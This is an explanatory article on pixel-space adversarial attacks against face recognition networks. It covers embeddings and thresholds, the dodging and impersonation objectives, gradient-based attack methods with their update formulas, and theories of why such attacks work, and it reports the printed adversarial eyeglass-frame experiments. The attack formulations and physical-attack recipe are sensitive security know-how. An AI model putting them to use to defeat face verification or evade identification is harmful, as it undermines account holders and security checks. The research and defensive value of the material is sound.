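# Pixel-space adversarial attacks on face recognition models

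## How does a face recognition model decide who someone is, and what is a pixel-space attack on it?

Face recognition is the automatic matching of photographed faces to people. Phone owners use it to unlock their devices, border agencies to compare travellers with their passports, and police to search collections of mugshots. Since the mid-2010s, most systems have relied on a deep neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by training the network on example images. The network converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system compares two embeddings to judge whether two photographs show the same person.

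In a pixel-space attack, the attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so that they shift the embedding the model computes from the photograph. The system may then fail to recognise someone or mistake one person for another. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on face recognition since 2016.

### From photograph to embedding

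A face recognition system usually runs several steps before its network computes the embedding, as Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*. A detector first finds a face in the photograph and draws a box around it. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture so that these fall in standard positions. The system then crops away the background and resizes the face to the dimensions the network accepts. Alignment has a large effect on accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz report that it raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a Google model from 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test, removing about two thirds of its errors.

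*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of how well face recognition models withstand attack, uses face images prepared this way, each 112 by 112 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each face is a list of 37,632 numbers. The network reduces this to a much shorter list, often of 512 numbers, and usually rescales it so that its length as a vector is one. Each face is then a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions, and only the direction of the vector matters.

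Training gives the directions their meaning. In the simplest scheme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes, developers show the network two photographs at a time and adjust its parameters to raise the similarity score if they show the same person and lower it if they don't. Many models, including the widely used ArcFace, learn by classification instead. During training, the network has an extra layer after the embedding, with one output for each person in the training set. A network trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of ten million photographs that academic developers have often used, would need about 100,000 outputs. The layer holds a vector for each person, of the same length as the embedding, and the person's score depends on how closely the photograph's embedding lines up with that vector. As training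 raises the correct person's score and lowers the others, photographs of the same person gather around one direction and photographs of different people spread apart. ArcFace also adds a margin, which requires the embedding to be closer to the correct person's vector than to any other by a set angle. This packs each person's photographs more tightly together.

After training, developers remove the last layer because its outputs correspond only to people in the training set, which is very unlikely to include a bank's new customer. Keeping the layer would require collecting photographs of every new customer and retraining the network. Without it, the bank can enrol a customer by running a single photograph through the network and storing the embedding. This works because the features that distinguish 100,000 public figures mostly distinguish other people too, though less reliably for groups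 underrepresented in the training photographs.

Discarding the layer also changes the attacker's task. An attacker targeting an ordinary image classifier tries to raise or lower the score of a label such as "cat". A deployed face recognition model has no labels, so the attacker must change the embedding itself, which researchers call a feature-level attack.

### One comparison or a million

Face recognition systems use embeddings for verification and identification. In verification, or one-to-one matching, someone claims an identity and the system compares a new photograph with the one on file for that identity, as at a passport gate. In identification, or one-to-many matching, no one claims an identity, and the system compares the photograph with a gallery of stored embeddings to find out whether the person is among them. Some identification algorithms perform one comparison for each gallery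 entry and sort the scores, while others work differently, according to *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of commercial algorithms.

A search of a larger gallery is more likely to produce a false match. If a model wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people, searching a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots for someone who is not in it will produce 1.6 false matches on average. If the comparisons were independent, about 80% of these searches would produce at least one. Identification therefore needs a far stricter criterion, a human reviewer, or both. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm in NIST's 2025 results for a gallery of this size gave a false match in about one search in 300 and missed a correct match about once in 2,000. Again assuming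 independence, that false match rate is roughly two per billion comparisons.

Most attack research concerns verification. Yang and colleagues chose it because it has a well-defined test protocol and because results on single comparisons are also a good guide to identification.

### The decision rule

Write f(x) for the embedding that a model computes from an image x. Yang and colleagues measure how far apart two images are by the squared distance between their embeddings:

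d(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The system declares the images to be of the same person if d is smaller than a threshold t, and of different people otherwise.

Many papers and products use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, in place of distance. For vectors of length one the choice makes no difference. Multiplying out the square of the distance between two vectors a and b gives ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. The first two terms each equal one, and the product a·b is the cosine, c, so

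d = 2 − 2c

The squared distance ranges from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for embeddings that point in opposite directions. A high cosine means a small distance, so a system that uses cosines accepts a pair when their cosine is above its threshold.

In RobFR, for example, ArcFace's threshold is a squared distance of 1.432. Solving 1.432 = 2 − 2c gives a cosine of 0.284, or an angle of about 73.5 degrees. Two photographs therefore count as the same person even when their embeddings are 73 degrees apart.

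An angle this wide can still separate most people because the embeddings have 512 dimensions. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.284 is more than six standard deviations above average. Embeddings of real faces are not random directions, however, and those of siblings or twins can lie very close together. The other models that Yang and colleagues trained or downloaded have thresholds between 1.083 and 1.683, or angles from about 63 to 81 degrees.

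None of these numbers carries over from one model to another. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, states that no standard governs the contents of an embedding or the scale of the score. In RobFR, the threshold was 0.326 for Microsoft's commercial service and 51.23 for Tencent's, each on the company's own scale. NIST also cautions that a similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to one person.

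### Choosing the threshold

Any threshold allows two kinds of error. The false match rate (called the false accept rate in older papers) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The genuine accept rate, or true accept rate, is one minus the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts. A stricter threshold lowers both the false match rate and the genuine accept rate. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim of "99.5% accuracy" alone, and Grother and colleagues would ask at what false match rate the vendor measured it.

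Whoever runs the system sets the threshold, based on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a bank's system makes a false match, a thief may get into an account, whereas after a false non-match the customer only has to try again or type a password. A bank will therefore reject a fair number of real customers to keep thieves out. Apple, whose Face ID protects phones and payments, claims a false match rate of about one in a million. Someone sorting a family photo album has the opposite preference, because they want every picture of their grandmother and can remove any pictures of a great-aunt that are included by mistake.

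A threshold meant for one use can cause errors in another, as a public dispute over Amazon's Rekognition service shows. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which was suitable for finding celebrities on social media, although the service's documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU replied that a default with such results was itself dangerous.

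Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold in RobFR to the value that gave the highest accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs whose standard test has 6,000 pairs. These thresholds suit neither a bank nor a police force, because 6,000 pairs are too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million, and a threshold that maximises overall accuracy will generally be looser than one a bank would choose. Attack results depend on the threshold, as a later worked example shows.

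A single threshold also does not protect everyone equally. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top-performing algorithm in NIST's March 2025 results had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50, roughly 300 times higher, for west African women over 65. NIST compared people of the same sex, age group and region of birth in these tests, so the rates apply more to look-alikes than to random strangers.

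The best systems are now very accurate on unaltered photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the leading algorithm in NIST's evaluation as of 30 March 2026, with its threshold set for one false match in a million, missed about one in 500 genuine pairs of mugshots and about one in 30 genuine pairs of kiosk and visa photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs that month missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at the same false match rate. The leaders had changed again by September, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

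### What counts as a small change

These error rates are for unaltered photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model errs while people still see the same thing. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish such alterations from spoofing with masks or replayed videos, which takes place in front of the camera, and from digital manipulation that generates all or part of a new face. In a pixel-space attack, the attacker keeps the same face in the picture and directly chooses a small change to each pixel value.

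Researchers need a definition of "small" that a computer can check. They subtract the original image from the altered one, value by value, and measure the differences with a norm, a formula that turns a list of numbers into a single size. Two norms are most common in work on faces.

The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign. If it is 8, no colour value in the picture has moved by more than 8 steps out of 255, though every one may have moved by that much. The L2 norm is the ordinary geometric length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A limit on the L2 norm caps the overall size of the change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the picture.

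If an attacker changes each of the 37,632 values in the 112 by 112 face image by exactly 8, the change has an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of 8 times the square root of 37,632, or about 1,552. It looks like a faint grain over the whole picture. An L2 limit of 1,552 would also let the attacker turn about a dozen black pixels fully white and leave the rest alone, but an L-infinity limit of 8 would not.

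Researchers write the limit as ε (epsilon) and call it the norm bound or the perturbation budget. A value of ε is meaningful only with its norm and scale. Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second.

### Dodging and impersonation

Someone attacking a face recognition system may attempt dodging or impersonation. Dodging means making the model fail to match a person to their own photograph, for instance to escape a watchlist. Impersonation means making it match one person to a chosen other person, for instance to get into the other person's account.

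Yang and colleagues write both as constrained optimisation problems, in which one searches for the best value of some quantity among all candidates that satisfy a condition. Let x be the photograph that the attacker can alter, x′ the altered version, and xʳ the reference photograph with which the system will compare it. In dodging, x and xʳ are two photographs of the same person, and the attacker looks for the x′ that will

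maximise ‖f(x′) − f(xʳ)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

In impersonation, x and xʳ show different people, and the attacker looks for the x′ that will

minimise ‖f(x′) − f(xʳ)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The small p indicates the norm, either 2 or infinity. Each formula contains two distances. The distance to maximise or minimise is between the embeddings of the altered photograph and the reference photograph. The other distance, which the condition limits, is between the pixels of the altered photograph and those of its own original. This limit stands in for the requirement that people should not notice the change.

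Dodging succeeds once the distance between embeddings reaches the threshold t, and impersonation succeeds once it falls below t, so the attacker does not need to find the true maximum or minimum distance.

The difficulty of each attack depends on t. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that two photographs of one woman have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, and that her photograph and a stranger's have a cosine of 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees. At ArcFace's threshold in RobFR, 73.5 degrees, dodging has to widen the first angle by a little over 20 degrees, and impersonation has to narrow the second by about 14. If the operator tightens the threshold to a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees, dodging needs only 7 degrees and impersonation needs 27. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so a success rate for either attack is hard to interpret without the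 threshold.

The difficulty of an attack depends on the direction the embedding has to move as well as the angle. A dodging attack can push the embedding in any direction away from the reference, whereas an impersonation attack has to bring it close to one particular person's. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder.

Researchers report results in two main ways. The first is the attack success rate, which is the share of photograph pairs on which the model gives the wrong answer when attacked at a fixed ε, the limit on the size of the change. The second is the median, across pairs, of the smallest ε at which the attack works. A higher median means the model is more robust.

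### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain f, the model itself, and attackers differ in how much of it they can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate exactly how changing any pixel would move the embedding. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, as is normally the case with a commercial service. The attacker can instead build the altered photograph using a surrogate model whose parameters they do have, then try it on the target. If it works on the target too, researchers say the adversarial example transfers. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, the semi-white-box attack, in which the attacker uses the target model to train a second network that produces adversarial examples, and then no longer needs the target.

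Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is available in the real world, since companies seldom publish their models' parameters. That is fair for commercial products, but surrogate models are easy to get. RobFR included FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace as public downloads, and anyone who has one of these models has white-box access to it.

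## How are the pixel changes computed, and why can such small ones matter?

White-box attackers compute pixel changes with methods that came from research on object classifiers. Researchers adapted these methods to faces mainly by changing the quantity that the attacker tries to raise or lower.

### The discovery in object classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change in the L2 norm that would make the network output that class. Because no practical method solves this problem exactly for a deep network, they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss, a number that falls as the network becomes more confident in the chosen class. They repeated the search with different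 weightings to find the smallest change they could.

The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied. AlexNet, then a leading object classifier, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", regardless of what it showed. The average change across 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the adversarial images also fooled a second network trained on entirely different images, so the weakness was not limited to one training run.

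They also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the limits for its eight main layers gives a factor of almost 800,000. Because this is an upper limit, its large size does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough limit would have ruled them out.

### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow original search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of a quantity with respect to an image lists, for each pixel value, how fast the quantity rises as that value rises. Developers compute gradients when they train a network, to learn how to adjust its parameters. The attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the image while keeping the parameters fixed.

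For faces, the quantity is d(x, xʳ), the squared distance between the embeddings of the attacker's photograph and the reference photograph. Yang and colleagues write the one-step dodging attack as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇d(x, xʳ))

Here ∇d is the gradient with respect to x, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. If ε is 8, every pixel value goes up or down by 8, whichever increases the distance. For impersonation, the plus sign becomes a minus, so the distance shrinks.

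Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

x′ = x + ε · ∇d(x, xʳ) / ‖∇d(x, xʳ)‖₂

A pixel value with ten times the influence then moves ten times as far.

### Repeated steps

The gradient describes the model only at the point where the attacker computed it. After a move, some pixel values may have more influence than before, and others may now push the distance the wrong way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Starting from x′₀ = x, the version for faces is

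x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇d(x′ₖ, xʳ)))

where k counts the steps and α is the step size. The clip operation, also known as projection, returns the image to the permitted range. If a pixel value started at 100 and ε is 8, a step that would take it to 109 leaves it at 108. Clipping also keeps every value between 0 and 255. Under an L2 limit, projection shrinks the whole change to length ε whenever it has grown longer.

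Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer, which is 10 steps for an ε of 8. In their white-box tests, Yang and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.075ε, which add up to 1.5ε, more than enough to reach the limit of ε.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied a variant, usually called projected gradient descent, that starts from a random point within the limit. The random start matters for dodging if the attacker has only one photograph. When x and xʳ are the same image, the distance and its gradient are both zero, so the plain method has no direction to follow.

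Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The altered images it produced were far apart, with changes roughly at right angles to one another, but they all raised the loss by nearly the same amount. The researchers concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients alone is unlikely to do much better. In tests on faces, Yang and colleagues found that a random starting point made little difference, and they reported only results without one.

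### Momentum

Repeated steps can fit an altered image too closely to one model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that a single step "underfits" the model because it treats the model as linear, while repeated steps settle into a poor local solution that works only on the model in hand. They proposed keeping a running total of past gradients and following that total:

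gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇d(x′ₖ, xʳ) / ‖∇d(x′ₖ, xʳ)‖₁

x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

The total g starts at zero. The L1 norm in the first line is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it gives each step's gradient equal weight. The number μ is the fraction of the old total kept at each step. Setting μ to 0 makes the method the same as plain repetition. Yang and colleagues set it to 1, which keeps the whole total.

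Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples using one object classifier, Inception v3. A single-step method fooled that classifier on 72.3% of images, and two repeated-step methods, one with momentum and one without, fooled it on all of them. On a related model that was not used to build the examples, the success rates were 28.2% for the single step, 22.8% for repeated steps without momentum and 48.8% for repeated steps with momentum.

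### Searching for the smallest change

The methods above fix ε and push the embedding as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that works, as the earliest attacks had. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised a weighted sum, but they tested seven formulas for the term that measures whether the attack has succeeded. The best formula compared the network's raw score for the target label with its highest score for any other label.

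A deployed face recognition model has no label scores, so Yang and colleagues put the threshold t in their place. For dodging, the attacker looks for the x′ that will

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ · max(t − d(x′, xʳ), 0)

While the distance is below the threshold, the second term is positive and the search favors changes that increase the distance. Once the model rejects the pair, that term is zero and the search only reduces the size of the change. For impersonation, d and t swap places. The attacker sets the weight λ, which balances the two terms, by trial and error. If λ is too low, the attack fails, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary.

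Yang and colleagues measured how large a change each method needed in white-box attacks on 15 models. These are their medians for ArcFace, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The L2 figures are divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so they are a kind of average change per value.

| Method | L-infinity, dodging | L-infinity, impersonation | L2, dodging | L2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
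| One step | 1.97 | 1.42 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Repeated steps | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 1.62 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Carlini and Wagner | not tested | not tested | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Even the crudest method succeeded on half the pairs with a change of less than 2 steps out of 255. Momentum was slightly worse than plain repetition, which fits its purpose of making the changes work better on other models, with some loss of precision on the model used to compute them.

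Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging in 14 of the 15 models, including this one, although Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder. The discrepancy is probably due to their loose thresholds, which make impersonation easier.

### Why attacks on faces target the embedding

A feature-level loss uses the target's own embedding and changes the same distance that the system compares with its threshold. To impersonate someone, an attacker with a complete surrogate model could instead keep its classification layer and raise the score of the target's label, as in attacks on object classifiers. But the target is usually someone outside the training set, who has no label. The attacker would have to substitute the training-set person whose label scores highest on the target's photograph, which would move the embedding towards a look-alike.

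Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, compared the two kinds of loss. (An earlier method, LOTS, had already used a feature-level attack on faces.) They trained four networks of the same design, each on a different collection of faces, and paired each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 target photographs, giving 10,000 pairs of different people. For each pair, they used one network as the surrogate to alter the source photograph by at most 10 steps out of 255, then tested the altered photograph on the other three. They counted an attack as successful when the network being tested accepted the pair at a threshold set for one false match in 1,000.

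The feature-level loss did better than the label loss in all 12 combinations of surrogate and target. With repeated steps, its success rate averaged 27.8%, against 11.2% for the label loss. With a single step, the averages were 13.1% and 5.5%. The best combination reached 66.0% with the feature-level loss, against 31.9% with the label loss.

Zhong and Deng suggest that the missing labels and the very large number of training identities make label-level attacks harder and reduce the similarity between models, whereas different models' embedding spaces have more in common. They did not test these causes separately. They measured only transfer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of loss matters to an attacker with white-box access to the target.

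### How tiny changes add up

A change of 2 steps out of 255 is tiny for any one pixel value, but a face image has 37,632 of these values and the attacker can change all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the combined effect of these small changes is enough to explain adversarial examples, even in a model as simple as a weighted sum.

Suppose that a score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε will raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Each value then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and the total effect is

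ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Now suppose that each value instead moves up or down by ε at random. The effects mostly cancel and average zero. Their typical size is the standard deviation. Each value contributes a variance of ε²wᵢ², and because the moves are independent the variances add, so the standard deviation is

ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂

The aligned change therefore moves the score ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, whatever ε is. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). For large n, ‖w‖₁ is then close to nσ√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is close to σ√n, which gives

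‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ≈ √(2n/π)

For n = 37,632 the ratio is about 155. Random noise would have to produce an effect 155 standard deviations from its average to match the aligned change, so noise that looks just as strong is almost harmless. The ratio depends on how evenly the weights are spread. It would be 194, the square root of n, if they were all equal in size, and 1 if a single pixel value carried all the weight. It also doubles when the picture's width and height double.

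An attack has to change the score by more than the real differences between faces do, as well as by more than random noise does. Suppose that two photographs differ by 50 steps at each pixel value, in a pattern unrelated to the weights. Their scores will typically differ by 50‖w‖₂. Changing each pixel value by a single step, aligned with the weights, moves the score by 155‖w‖₂, about three times as much. A trained model's weights do follow real differences between people, so the actual ratio would be smaller.

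For small enough changes to the image, a face recognition model behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels. If η is the change to the image, the cosine similarity c with the reference photograph changes by approximately ∇c · η, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its entry in the gradient. The gradient's entries act as the weights, so the one-step method makes exactly the aligned change from the derivation.

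Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that this approximation stays good over a useful range because developers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. As evidence, they showed how well a linear attack works. A purely linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% wrong after a one-step attack with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white. At the same ε, a non-linear network classifying all ten digits got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A third network, which was far from linear because it responded only to inputs close to stored patterns, got 55.4% wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its wrong answers.

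According to the linear account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, so almost any sufficiently large change in roughly the right direction will produce one. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested earlier that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images.

### What the linear argument leaves out

Face recognition models are not exactly linear over the range that attackers use, so recomputing the gradient helps. In Yang and colleagues' tests of dodging under an L-infinity limit, the median change needed was 18% to 66% larger with one step than with repeated steps, depending on the model. The gradient must therefore change direction appreciably when pixel values move by only one or two on the 0–255 scale. Still, one step succeeded with a median change below 3 in every model, so the linear approximation explains much of why such small changes work.

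Other evidence counts more heavily against the linear explanation. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. If the network were linear, those changes would have lowered the loss. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the space of images into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its one-step adversarial version share a region, as the linear explanation assumes. The two were in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction, so the network was less linear in the direction the attack uses. This doesn't make the one-step method less effective, since the formulas on either side of a boundary can be similar, but it undercuts the explanation of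 why the method works.

The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces a model that gives so much total weight to faint patterns, or why models trained separately often share a weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they share weaknesses because they all resemble the same linear classifier. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative in 2016 based on the boundary between classes. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt so that it passes very close to the images in a direction of little variation, without causing errors on ordinary photographs.

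### Predictive patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that models become sensitive to faint patterns because those patterns predict the right answer. Developers train models for accuracy, and that goal doesn't favour patterns that people can see.

An invented example shows how this fits with the linear argument. Suppose that each of the 37,632 pixel values is on average half a step above or below a midpoint, depending on which of two people the photograph shows, and that lighting and pose add independent random variation of about 20 steps to each value. Nobody could see the half-step. But a model that adds up all the values with the right signs gets a total of 18,816 steps in the right direction, against random variation of about 3,880, and confuses the two people less than once in a million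 photographs. An attacker who moves every value one step the other way reverses this otherwise reliable pattern, and the model is wrong almost every time.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but its average falls to zero or below under such an attack.

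Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it with that class. A photograph that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained normally. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

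Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might carry traces of the new class's visible features, and he measured a small effect. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection because Ilyas and colleagues always moved a given class to the same wrong class, for example every dog to "cat". A network that learned from the visible features would call every dog in the test a cat, so those features could only lower its accuracy. The network trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy on the test.

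The account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained separately on similar data will tend to find the same predictive patterns, so an attack on those patterns works on all of them. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

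*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features throughout medical imaging. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which standard models do worse than models trained to resist attack, and attributes the errors to non-robust features. People may also be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people who were shown certain kinds of adversarial images agreed with the machine's labels at rates well above chance.

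In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how meaningful the patterns are. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy of networks trained by the same method on normal images. With non-robust features, that figure fell to 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This objection is limited for face recognition, because developers mostly train face models with identity labels, and the shortcuts work in that setting.

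Non-robust features cannot explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that a new network learned nothing useful from and that did not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with random parameters, which have learned no patterns from data.

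Another proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions representing different concepts then overlap, so a change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to make a model vulnerable, and presents this as an addition to explanations based on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause. Its evidence comes mostly from toy models, but it also reports that training a standard image classifier to resist attack changed how much superposition the classifier had.

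## What did the first attacks on face recognition find?

### From invisible noise to printed spectacles

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked three face recognition networks, with full access to their parameters. The largest was VGG Face, a public network trained on about 2.6 million photographs to recognise 2,622 celebrities. The researchers built the other two by keeping most of VGG Face's layers and training a new final stage. One recognised 10 people and the other 143, and both groups included three of the researchers, who later tested the attack in person.

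All three networks still had their classification layer, so they classified each face as the most probable person instead of comparing embeddings. To impersonate someone, the attacker took up to 300 gradient steps to raise the score of that person's label. To dodge recognition, the attacker lowered the score of their own label in the same way.

At first, Sharif and colleagues let the attacker alter any pixel on the face. For each test, they randomly picked 20 of VGG Face's celebrities and used three photographs of each. Every attempt to dodge recognition or impersonate a randomly chosen celebrity succeeded. They set no norm bound, but the change to a face pixel averaged only 1.7 steps out of 255, which a viewer would be unlikely to notice.

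The researchers then abandoned whole-face noise because they wanted an attack that works in front of a camera. Someone standing at a passport gate doesn't control the picture's pixel values and can't recolour their skin to within two steps out of 255. When the researchers printed and scanned a pattern, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times the size of the change that had fooled the network. This suggests that printed noise wouldn't work either, but doesn't prove it, since Kurakin and colleagues fooled an object classifier that same year with photographs of printed adversarial images.

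Spectacle frames avoid the problem because their colours can be strong without looking out of place. The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture. When Sharif and colleagues added them digitally and altered only their colours, dodging succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts on VGG Face. They suggest the rate was lower on VGG Face because it distinguishes 2,622 people, so the regions it assigns to other people sometimes lie between the attacker and the target.

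A printed pattern has to meet more conditions. It must work on many photographs of the wearer, its colours must change gradually enough for a camera to capture, and a printer must be able to reproduce them. For impersonation, the researchers looked for the pattern r that would

minimise Σ loss(x + r) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, and the loss falls as the target's score rises. Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. The non-printability score (NPS) is high for colours far from any the printer can produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. Three of the researchers wore the resulting eyeglass frames, printed on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair, in a room without outside windows. These are the shares of photographs on which each attack worked.

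| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts only photographs on which the target's probability exceeded a threshold that an operator might reasonably set, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger. Each wearer had one randomly chosen target per network, so the spread from 0% to 100% probably comes more from the pairing of wearer and target than from the size of the network. Wearer C could not dodge the 10-person network with the standard frames, so his figures for that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. He was the only person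 in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), the same group repeated the test with more head movement and a second type of network, OpenFace. Average success with the 2016 method fell from about 96% to 67% for dodging and from about 68% to 31% for impersonation. Most of the fall in dodging came from wearer C, who failed completely on three of the four networks. The other two wearers still averaged about 95%.

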